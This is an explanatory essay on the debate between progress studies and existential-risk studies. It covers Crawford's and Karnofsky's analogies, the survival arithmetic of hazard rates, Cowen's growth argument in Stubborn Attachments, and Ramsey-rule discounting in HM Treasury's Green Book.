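# Speed versus safety: the dispute between progress studies and existential-risk studies

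## Two movements and what they disagree about

Progress studies and existential-risk studies are young intellectual movements that tend to disagree about how fast technology should advance. Progress studies examines what caused the rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution and how to sustain or speed it up. Existential-risk studies examines the possibility that humanity could end its own history, most likely with some technology it has yet to build. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's future welfare. Risk researchers study such catastrophes and prioritize preventing them. Progress advocates, inside and outside the movement, argue for faster science, technology and growth.

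Neither group thinks the progress of the last two centuries was a mistake, so their dispute differs from the more familiar one between technology enthusiasts and people who dislike technology.

### Where the movements came from

The name "progress studies" dates from July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an essay in *The Atlantic*. They used "progress" to mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. In *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an excerpt that Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution, they complained that research on progress was scattered across fields whose members rarely meet. For example, psychometricians, sociologists, historians of creativity and economists each know something about how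 to select and train talented students. Cowen and Collison also wanted researchers in the new field to act on what they learned, which would make it "closer to medicine than biology" (quoted in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress*).

Many academics replied that a large literature on progress already existed. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) noted their "righteous indignation" but thought that many crucial questions about economic progress remained open.

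Organizations followed. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder, began working full-time on his blog about the history of technology, and later founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which runs an annual conference in Berkeley and trains writers. *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) lists 42 fellows chosen from nearly 400 applicants. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched in January 2022, works on federal policy on research funding, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. A good part of its work is now on AI. In August 2026 it published recommendations on preparing for increasingly automated AI research, and in October it published a plan to double America's AI lead over China by the end of 2027.

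Existential-risk studies has an older founding text, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition matters to the dispute with progress advocates because it includes disasters that people survive. In one class of these, which Bostrom called "crunches", humanity gets stuck for good, perhaps because a repressive world government stops technological progress or because the technical obstacles prove too great. By this definition, a civilization that never developed advanced technology would already have failed, so Bostrom declined to blame technology for the dangers it brings. Still, he thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, and he thought it misguided to put the overall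 chance of existential disaster below 25%. He proposed as a rule of thumb that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding such a disaster.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which came out of the institute, estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded in 2012, still operates. The centre's current director, S. M. Amadae, specializes in nuclear security. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes a free textbook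 and course on nuclear weapons that the centre released in 2026.

Many people belong to both camps, and some funders support both. Many risk researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its funders helped to start the Institute for Progress. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $480,000 from the Future Fund by July 2022, and gives the think tank's purpose as speeding up progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". The think tank's biotechnology agenda includes preventing pandemics. The 2026 Roots of Progress fellows include a researcher who writes about AI and biosecurity, and one of the three tracks at that year's conference was "Security & Resilience".

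### The road trip

In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (June 2021; "EA" is effective altruism and "XR" is existential risk), Crawford asked risk researchers to help find the exact point of disagreement. The essay compares humanity to people in a car on the highway of progress. In the analogy, both sides like the trip and agree that faster is better so long as the car does not crash. Risk researchers think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates, and some would brake. Progress advocates think the car is already losing speed. They also want better steering, but consider it secondary.

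Crawford's main worry was that if the future could hold a quadrillion lives, even a slight reduction in existential risk might seem to justify any sacrifice today, including another century of poverty. Crawford compared this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit determines every decision.

Several commenters rejected the comparison because they did not think the chances were tiny. One guessed that people working on AI safety could together reduce the risk by about three percentage points. But commenters on the risk side disagreed about how long a delay a given reduction in risk would justify. One had quoted Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Crawford asked whether a reduction of 0.001% would then be worth 10,000 years, and the commenter said yes,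 in the abstract. Another would refuse a 10-million-year delay for a one-point reduction, since everyone now alive would lose the benefits.

Another reply changed the road-trip analogy. The point of a road trip is the journey, and the holiday is short, so too much caution means seeing nothing. But humanity might instead be making a one-way move to a new home, in which case arriving at all matters far more than arriving early.

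Other commenters thought Crawford had misread their position. They were asking where the next dollar or career would do the most good, and few of them wanted to stop progress. One, who thought faster technology was probably good on balance, pointed out that the world already spends around 2% of its output on research and development while almost nobody works on existential risk. Crawford came to suspect that most people in each camp consider the other's work somewhere between useful and harmless, but doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

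One commenter built a toy model in which human projects vary in quality, and bad projects destroy value much faster than good ones add it. Raising the average quality by a hundredth of a standard deviation turned the expected value of progress from negative to positive. The commenter admitted inventing the numbers, but the model shows how two people with nearly the same beliefs about the world could end up on opposite sides of the dispute.

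Later that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a similar analogy of a ship in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Rowers make the ship go faster, while steerers try to choose where it goes. He counted Collison and Cowen among the rowers. Karnofsky granted that rowing has the better record, since attempts to foresee and shape events more than a decade or two away have mostly disappointed, with Communism as the embarrassing case. He still favoured steering because he thought the big events ahead, above all advanced AI, are easier to foresee than those of the past were.

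Crawford returned to the subject in June 2024 with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* They found a lot of common ground. Both movements grew up among California technologists and economists, both treat technology as the main force shaping human life, and both want to influence which technologies arrive. Crawford supported testing AI models before release and tighter security for DNA synthesis. The two also agreed about far-UVC, a germicidal light that could clean indoor air, though for different reasons. Collier's friends wanted protection from engineered pandemics, while Crawford looked forward to the end of ordinary respiratory disease.

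Collier and Crawford differed more in temperament and method. Collier thought it worthwhile to put numbers on uncertain dangers even if the estimates are later discarded, whereas Crawford said progress advocates tend to refuse to give probabilities when there are too many unknowns. Crawford accepted that societies can and should steer technology, but complained that people praise the idea in the abstract, rarely say what to do in a particular field, and then end up calling for a halt. Collier noted that Bostrom had once wanted superintelligent AI sooner, as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as proof of how hard it is to know in advance what to speed up.

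### Four separate questions

People in these exchanges often talk past one another because "should progress go faster?" combines at least four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

The moral case for compounding growth, the debate over discounting and the tally of lives that would be lost to delay all depend heavily on how much the distant future counts. But that question is less decisive than it looks, because even someone who isn't a longtermist (a person who gives great weight to the far future) can worry about new technologies. Collier, who isn't one, doubts that anyone has good ways to influence the world a million years from now but still worries about technologies that may arrive within decades.

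The two movements also disagree about the size of the risk. Anyone weighing the benefits of science against the chance of catastrophe needs an estimate of that chance, as does anyone who discounts the future because civilization may not last. A low estimate favours speed. A commenter on Crawford's post observed that a very high one can too, because if doom is close to certain whatever anyone does, the best remaining project may be to make the time left as good as possible.

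Someone who cares about the far future and fears for it may still deny that slowing down would help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero. People who share these concerns can also disagree about whether greater wealth improves safety and whether the order of inventions matters more than their pace.

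Finally, the two movements disagree about whether a slowdown is feasible. Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could make a ban on a commercially valuable technology watertight. In the *Asterisk* dialogue, Crawford observed that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while progress advocates see it as fragile. The first view leads to the fear that a slowdown would fail, and the second to the fear that it would work and never end. The arguments about international competition in AI and the record of companies and governments that have tried to slow down are relevant to the first fear, and the history of stagnation is relevant to the second.

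### The arithmetic of survival

A simple example introduces most of the terms used in these arguments. Suppose a civilization needs 100 years, at its present pace, to get through a dangerous period of technological development, and faces a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each year. That yearly chance, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, is the *hazard rate*. The civilization's chance of surviving all 100 years is 0.998^100, or about 82%.

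A shortcut is to add up the hazard rate over time, here 0.2% times 100, to get 0.2. The chance of survival is then e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus 0.2, which is again 82%. The sum over all future time is the *cumulative risk*, or the area under the hazard-rate curve. It can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. In the main scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a recent model of AI development, the cumulative risk is about 1.39, which leaves a 25% chance of survival.

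The long-run chance of survival depends heavily on the hazard rate after the first 100 years. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that the rate is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. If so, the chance of survival in the example stays close to 82%. If the rate stays at 0.2% forever, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 14%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about two in a billion.

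The danger discussed so far is *state risk*, which lasts as long as civilization stays at a given level of technology. Existing nuclear arsenals are an example. *Transition risk* arises once, when people develop or first use something new. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and classifies the first superintelligent AI as a transition risk. Suppose the dangerous period ends with an invention that carries transition risk, and that this invention adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk at the present pace.

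| Pace | Years | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Twice as fast, equally careful | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Twice as fast, careless | 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Half as fast, very careful | 200 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 66% |

With these numbers, doubling the pace helps unless it more than doubles the transition risk. Halving the pace never helps, because the extra century adds more state risk than eliminating the transition risk would remove. If the annual state risk is a tenth as high, at 0.02%, halving the pace helps if the extra time lowers the transition risk by more than a fifth. Much of the argument over speed is about which of these two cases is closer to reality.

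Values matter as well as probabilities. *Pure time preference* means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, not because it might never come. At a rate of 1% a year, a good life a century from now counts 37% as much as the same life today, and one five centuries from now counts less than 1% as much. Someone who accepts that rate will care much less about the long future after the dangerous period, and relatively more about how well people live during it.

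Suppose, finally, that the invention at the end also cures ageing. At double speed it arrives in 50 years, in time for many of today's young people, but at the present pace almost nobody now alive will see it. People who hold a *person-affecting view* judge a choice by its effects on people who already exist, so they could prefer the careless fast route, with its 70% chance of survival, to the present pace with 74%. People who hold an *impersonal view* also count those who may never exist, so they value the extra four percentage points far more than one generation's longer lives. Crawford told the commenters in 2021 that sympathy for the person-affecting view might explain a preference for speed, and that this preference might change if people had already stopped dying of old age. He said that perhaps this was the crux.

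## The moral case for compounding growth

Crawford wants faster progress partly out of sympathy for people alive today. Tyler Cowen, the economist who helped to name progress studies, argues for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) mainly for the sake of people who do not exist yet. Many risk researchers start from the same concern for future people, so the book is a good test of whether that concern favours speed or safety.

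Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have never agreed on how to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen takes up this problem in the book, and thinks it doesn't arise when differences in wealth are very large. He observes in his summary for Cato Unbound (2019) that life in Denmark is better for virtually everyone than life in Burkina Faso or in the Denmark of 1930. If a much richer society is plainly better, we have reason to favour the choices that lead to one.

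### From wealth to a rule for policy

Cowen's first premise is that wellbeing depends heavily on wealth. By wealth he means "wealth plus", his term for something broader than gross domestic product (GDP). According to a review by AIER, a free-market research institute, wealth plus includes leisure time and environmental amenities, so a country that raised its GDP by working every weekend and polluting its rivers might have gained nothing.

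Cowen defended the link between wealth and happiness in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Wiblin was research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Within a country, Cowen said, richer people are much happier than poorer ones. The pattern across countries is weaker, but he suspects that people in poor countries judge their lives by a lower standard. Kenyans, for example, tell pollsters that they are fairly happy with their health care. Surveys also miss people who died because nobody had yet invented the medicine they needed.

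It is harder to say how much clean air a given amount of leisure is worth. The Cato Institute's critical review, *Stubborn Attachments*, appeals to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social one can meet a few modest conditions at once. "Society" may therefore have no consistent view of what wealth plus contains. Cowen's best answer is that nobody needs exact weights when one society is three to five times richer than another. That seems right, but it only helps with policies whose effects eventually become that large.

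The second premise is that future people count about as much as present ones. Cowen told Wiblin that if you discount wellbeing at 5% or 7% a year, a nickel today can outweigh the survival of the world some centuries from now. He also imagines astronauts who leave Earth at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged very little. He thinks their speed is no reason to care less about their safety. Cowen accepts that firms discount their cash flows, and his argument doesn't require the discount rate on wellbeing to be exactly zero, only low enough that a much better future still carries decisive weight.

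The third premise is arithmetic. Income that grows at rate g for t years multiplies by (1 + g)^t.

| Years | Growth at 2% | Growth at 3% | How much richer at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 times | 4.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 7.2 times | 19.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 52 times | 369 times | 7 times |
| 500 | 20,000 times | 2.6 million times | 131 times |

Cowen's favourite historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1990. He writes that if it had grown one percentage point more slowly each year, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. He compares a healthy economy to the "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop devised by the economist Frank Knight that grows forever without tending.

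Growth can outweigh other goals because it compounds. Suppose a policy makes everyone 20% richer at once but lowers annual growth from 2% to 1.8%. After 93 years, people are poorer than they would have been without the policy, and the gap keeps widening. If people in the next century matter as much as people alive today, the policy is bad.

This reasoning is strongest when a change permanently raises the growth *rate*, and few policies can be relied on to do that. An extra point of growth that lasts only ten years leaves income about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain is well worth having if it persists, but it is far smaller than the 2.7-fold difference in the table. Cowen's evidence mostly supports the weaker claim that early gains last, rather than that they keep compounding. He told Wiblin that countries that did well several centuries ago still tend to do well, and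 mentioned a paper in which a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity now. Cowen names as his weakest point the fear that progress reverts to the mean, in which case even these gains would not last.

Cowen concludes from these premises that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth, subject to human rights that are absolute or nearly so. He says little about what those rights are or why they hold, beyond the intuition that some acts are too horrible to commit. His example is the Chinese government's mass detention camps in the country's northwest. He argues that the violation of rights there is certain, while any stability and growth the camps might bring is speculative.

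In practice the rule is less demanding than it sounds. In the debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the philosopher Agnes Callard complained that Cowen starts from a radical premise and ends up endorsing more or less the world we have, advising people to work hard, save and look after their families. Cowen replied that he would spend much less on the elderly and more on the young, and would have most people give away a tenth of their income. The economist Eli Dourado thought growth maximization would change much more than that. His list included denser cities, far more immigration, more basic research and laxer safety standards for new technologies. He argued that today's standards would probably have prevented trains, cars and planes.

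### What "sustainable" commits Cowen to

A risk researcher can accept every premise so far and still ask why the growth rate should come first. If future people count fully, all of them lose everything if civilization ends. Wiblin asked Cowen why anyone should focus on raising growth rather than on making sure it never falls to zero.

Cowen replied that the word "sustainable" already covers this, since a growth path that ends in collapse fails his test. He wrote much more about existential risk in early drafts of the book, but cut that material after Richard Posner and others published books on the subject. He says he never repudiated it. He also thinks growth and stability usually go together, because poor societies get conquered or fail to cope with drought. He expects that if the United States stopped growing, some free countries would fall or cease to be free, and there would be less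 money for science, including the science that might one day stop an asteroid.

Wiblin thought this showed only that growth should be high enough to keep people hopeful and governments solvent. Going from 4% to 8% might not make anything more stable. Cowen didn't really dispute that, but said actual growth, at 2.7% in a boom year, was far too slow for the question to arise. That is a fair reply about the United States in 2018, but it makes his case for speed depend on how fast a country is already growing, and gives no general reason to prefer faster growth to safer growth.

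Dourado posed the conflict more sharply in Cato Unbound's *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (2019). Suppose an action has a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. On average, wealth rises by half, so a society that maximized expected wealth would take the bet. But a society that refused every bet with a terrible possible outcome could hardly grow. This leaves open how much risk growth can involve and still count as "sustainable."

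In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), Cowen answered that he would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49, because he puts special weight on the costs of extinction. He said his book offers no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, though he thinks such cases are uncommon because better institutions improve both. He also thinks his arguments work best for the range of outcomes that present growth trends might produce. A large part of the dispute between progress advocates and risk researchers is therefore outside the book's scope.

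### Growth cannot compound forever

The conflict gets worse over long periods because growth runs into physical limits much sooner than survival does. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

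Some readers objected that value need not come from using more matter, since people could keep inventing better experiences with the atoms they have. Karnofsky takes this seriously in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines a year in which every second is worth as much as the world's current annual output, then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person living such a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed even that total in roughly 9,000 years. Karnofsky says this doesn't prove that such growth is impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries.

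Growth would reach energy limits sooner. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel 2021) quotes a calculation that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, in about 400 years it will equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In the 2020 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said that energy does not look like a binding constraint and that there is plenty of room left on Earth, in underground cities and on ocean platforms. But he doubts that people will ever settle other star systems, so growth for many more centuries would have to come mostly from getting more value out of each unit of energy.

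Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the importance of faster growth depends on how long civilization lasts. If it ends in 500 years, growing at 3% instead of 2% makes it about a hundred times richer by then, which he considers a huge difference. But if it lasts for billions of years, nearly all of those years come after rapid growth has stopped, and the growth rate now only affects how soon civilization reaches that point.

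At 3% annual growth, the economy reaches Karnofsky's limit in about 5,500 years, some 2,700 years sooner than at 2%. Those 2,700 years are about three millionths of the lifetime of a civilization that lasts a billion years. Someone who gives every year equal weight should therefore give up the extra percentage point of growth, all the way until the economy reaches the limit, to reduce the chance of extinction by about three in a million.

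Crawford, commenting on Daniel's post, said he didn't trust his own ability to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude. He suggested that value might depend more on how matter is arranged than on how much of it there is. Daniel agreed that this was possible, but thought the chance of being so wrong about physics or value was too small to justify risking extinction. Crawford had worried that risk researchers let tiny probabilities of vast benefits dominate their decisions, but his own objection seems to rely on such a probability.

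### A few more centuries

Cowen takes another way out, which is to deny that civilization has that long. His estimates vary.

| Where | What Cowen said |
|---|---|
| Interview with Wiblin, 2018 | Collapse is very unlikely within 100 years, with at least a 10% chance within 1,000 |
| Talk at Stanford, quoted in the comments on Daniel's post | Advanced civilization probably has another 600 or 700 years |
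| Dwarkesh Podcast, 2020 | 700 or 800 years, an estimate made half in jest and half seriously |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | At best 700 or 800 years, which is "being generous" |

The collapse he described to Wiblin is a much poorer world of roving, violent bands, not necessarily extinction. The cause he fears most is war. He thinks the chance of a major war in any one year is small, but he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen* that an unlikely event will happen given enough time. He accepts that wars have become rarer, but suspects that each major war is worse than the last, and asks what will happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000.

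The estimates are hard to reconcile. With a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance of collapse in 1,000 years means civilization lasts about 9,500 years on average. An average of 750 years would mean a 74% chance of collapse within 1,000 years. "At least 10%" is compatible with 74%, but few people would describe it that way. In the Wiblin interview, Cowen also considered a scenario in which everything ends in 10,000 years, and said growth would still play the dominant role.

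It matters which figure he believes, because he has said that his conclusion depends on it. He explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the case for growth needs a time horizon that is neither too short nor too long. Growth has no time to compound if the end is near, and if the future is very long, "you just care about safety". Ben Eisenpress, commenting on Daniel's post, saw no other way for someone who doesn't discount the future to prioritize anything but survival.

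So Cowen favours growth partly because he is pessimistic, which is an awkward basis for his argument. If war is likely to end civilization within 800 years, preventing it is valuable even on his own horizon, since each century of survival would be richer than the last. If people could make war much less likely, the horizon would lengthen and safety would matter even more. His argument therefore works only if the danger is both large and hard to reduce. Cowen comes close to saying this. Almost anyone can do something for growth, but he told Wiblin that he did not know what most people could usefully do to prevent nuclear war, though he would recommend working on it and would like to fund it.

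That is a claim about what works, and a risk researcher can dispute it without rejecting Cowen's ethics. In *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, Aschenbrenner says that Cowen is wrong about how long civilization will last. Crawford told Eisenpress that he also disagreed with Cowen on this point, and that he wanted civilization to last millions or billions of years.

Cowen has also raised an objection to his own argument, and he doesn't claim to have an answer. If the chance of a long run of further growth is only 1%, his appeal to its eventual benefits begins to resemble Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite.

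### When people are already rich

Joshua Kim, who took part in the *Cato Unbound* debate as a progressive, accepted the arithmetic of compounding but questioned whether it settled the moral case for faster growth. Even with growth a little under 2% a year, American income per person would rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. If our grandchildren will be much richer than us anyway, he asked, why not share more now instead of making them richer still?

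Economists express this thought with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. The most common one has constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), with u(c) = ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so u is zero now. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra dollar is worth the same to everyone when γ = 0, while every doubling of income is worth the same when γ = 1. The economist Chad Jones's model of AI and growth, presented at Markus' Academy (2023), begins with γ = 1.

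Above 1 the behaviour changes. As c grows, c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero, so u can never exceed 1/(γ − 1). With γ = 2 the function is simply 1 − 1/c, and no amount of wealth brings it to 1. Applied to a century of growth, the formula gives these results:

| γ | Gain in utility at 2% growth | Gain at 3% growth | How much larger the gain is at 3% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 18.22 | 192% | None |
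| 1 | 1.98 | 2.96 | 49% | None |
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.948 | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 1.7% | 0.5 |

The same extra point of growth nearly triples the benefit in the first row and hardly changes it in the last. The argument also fails over a short horizon. If γ = 2 and civilization has 700 years left, growth of 2% gives people an average of 93% of the greatest possible gain over that period, and growth of 3% gives them 95%. The function also supports Kim's wish to share, because at γ = 2 a dollar is worth 52 times as much to someone today as to a descendant who is 7.2 times richer.

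Cowen concedes much of this. A utilitarian, he writes, has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a certain level of comfort. His stronger reply is that he is a pluralist, not a utilitarian. He also values creativity, discovery, beauty and tolerance for their own sake, and he thinks richer societies have more of all of them. This doesn't quite solve the problem, because he doesn't show that a society's second million discoveries are worth as much as its first. And when Wiblin asked whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen guessed that it could make life twice as good and quite a bit longer, so he seems to believe there is a limit to how much it can improve life.

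There are better replies, some of which Cowen makes in passing. Most people are still far from rich, and growth in rich countries helps them through trade and technologies they can adopt. Extra income still adds a lot to the wellbeing of someone living on a few dollars a day, although this favours catch-up growth in poor countries more than growth at the frontier. Growth also lengthens lives, and an extra decade of life is worth far more than a little extra consumption each year. And even if each person's wellbeing has a ceiling, the number of people can still grow. Cowen expects that once we learn to make lives as good as they can be, "it will just become a numbers game". But this last reply again depends on the far future, because it would take a long time for large numbers of additional people to live, and none of them will if civilization ends first.

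### Animals

Growth has increased harms as well as benefits. As people get richer they buy more meat, and industrial farms now raise and kill tens of billions of animals a year, many in conditions that Cowen himself compares to torture. Wealth plus measures only human lives. If animal suffering counts for much, the past two centuries of progress may look far worse than income figures suggest, and following a rule of maximizing growth could add to that suffering.

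Cowen lists this among the weak points of his book. He replies that nobody else has solved the problem, and that utilitarians in particular have no plausible way to weigh animal wellbeing against human wellbeing. That may be true, but a theory that can't say exactly how much animal wellbeing counts can still rule out that it counts for nothing. The reply is also unsatisfying from someone who argues that distance in time and space shouldn't reduce a being's moral importance. A more promising reply would be that richer societies can afford to treat animals better and may invent meat that needs no animals. Progress would then be part of the remedy, but only if people choose to develop and pay for these improvements, which a high growth rate doesn't guarantee.

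## Discounting for the chance that civilization ends

Cowen refuses to discount wellbeing just because it comes later, yet his case for growth depends on civilization lasting centuries rather than millions of years. The two positions are compatible because it still makes sense to give a benefit in the year 2500 less weight if there is a chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. Economists' standard discounting formula can account for this chance, and the British government uses a version of it to decide which railways and hospitals are worth building.

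### The Ramsey rule

The formula takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. It gives the rate r at which an extra pound of consumption loses value for each year that it is delayed:

r = δ + h + γg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, h is the hazard rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

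Each term is a separate reason why a future pound is worth less than a pound today. An extra pound is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c, so if consumption grows at rate g, the pound's value falls by a factor of e^(−γgt) over t years. An impatient person also multiplies by e^(−δt). The chance that anyone will be alive to spend the pound is e^(−ht). Multiplying the three factors together gives e^(−(δ + h + γg)t), which is discounting at the rate r.

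Setting δ to zero does not change h. Someone who cares as much about people in 2500 as about people today should still multiply a benefit in 2500 by the probability that it happens.

The last term applies to money, not to wellbeing. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February, officials discounted most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year but health at 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. For wellbeing, only δ and h remain, so someone with no pure time preference discounts it at the hazard rate alone.

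Suppose that the hazard rate is constant and that each year of civilization is worth v. The expected value of the whole future is then

V = ∫₀^∞ v·e^(−ht) dt = v/h.

Civilization's expected lifespan is 1/h years, so this is the value of one year multiplied by that lifespan. Halving the hazard rate therefore doubles the value of the future.

### What the hazard rate might be

Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which the British government published in 2006, allowed 0.1% a year for the chance of extinction. Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century equals about 0.18% a year if the danger is spread evenly. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 19%. These figures are judgements, with no past human extinctions to check them against.

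Researchers have better evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because humans and other mammals have lived with them for a long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 per year. The estimate is based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long mammalian species typically survive.

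| Estimate | Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Expected years, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dangers only (upper bound) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 870,000 |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| Ord | 0.18% | 16.7% | 550 |
| Oxford conference | 0.21% | 19% | 475 |
| Green Book allowance, read as a hazard rate | 1.0% | 63% | 100 |

Stern's figure is at least 870 times the natural rate, so if it is anywhere near right, almost all the danger comes from people.

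The last row is based on the Green Book, HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending. Its version of the Ramsey rule has a term L, for "catastrophic risk", where the formula above has h. In February 2026 the values were 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for L, 2.0% for growth and 1.0 for γ, which together give 3.5%. The Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. The 1.0% therefore doesn't mean that the Treasury expects civilization to last only another century on average.

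The Treasury asked two economists to review the rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, object that L combines existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommend keeping the 1% but justifying it as a premium for the tendency of ordinary projects to pay off best when society is already doing well and needs the money least. Added to a risk-free rate of 2%, this gives 3%.

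The government adopted 3% as its headline rate that autumn, and HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* on 28 October. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. On Freeman and Groom's reasoning, the extra 1% isn't an estimate of the chance that civilization ends, so neither side of the dispute should quote it as one.

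Their review also shows that the risk of catastrophe can raise or lower the discount rate. The risk of extinction raises it, because a pound saved for the future is wasted if everyone dies. But people who live through a disaster are poorer and need the pound more, so the risk of a survivable disaster is a reason to save and lowers the rate. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for this. For projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend an even lower rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth £640,000 today instead of £412,000. So even with ordinary discounting, a government can have good reason to pay for protection against disasters.

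### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to a philosophical critique of work on existential risk, reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds Stern and Ng equally credible would give equal odds to hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. The expected length of the future is 1,000 years at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, so the correct overall expectation is the average of the two, 5,500 years. Averaging the rates instead gives a discount rate of 0.055%, which implies only about 1,800 years.

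The difference arises because a civilization with the higher rate is unlikely to reach the distant future. If people are still around in 5,000 years, the lower rate was almost certainly the true one.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving that long | Chance that the higher rate is true, given survival | Effective hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055% |
| 100 | 95% | 48% | 0.053% |
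| 1,000 | 64% | 29% | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 1% | 0.011% |

The rate in the last column falls even though the true hazard rate, whichever it is, stays constant. Under the time of perils hypothesis, by contrast, the danger itself declines.

HM Treasury uses falling discount rates for a similar reason. Under the February guidance, the rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125, because nobody knows what the terms of the Ramsey rule will be that far ahead. A benefit a century away therefore counted for 5.1% of its value, compared with 3.2% at a constant 3.5%. Freeman and Groom think the uncertainty that matters is about growth. They found that the ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 are too small to justify much of a decline in the rate, but that the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth does justify one. Beyond 125 years,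 they would replace the standard schedule with an explicit study of welfare, since small errors in the rate make an enormous difference by then.

The same sensitivity affects estimates of how much the future is worth. Someone who is 99% sure of Stern's rate, but leaves a 1% chance that the true rate is as low as the natural one, should expect about 9,700 years instead of 1,000, with nearly all of that coming from the 1% chance.

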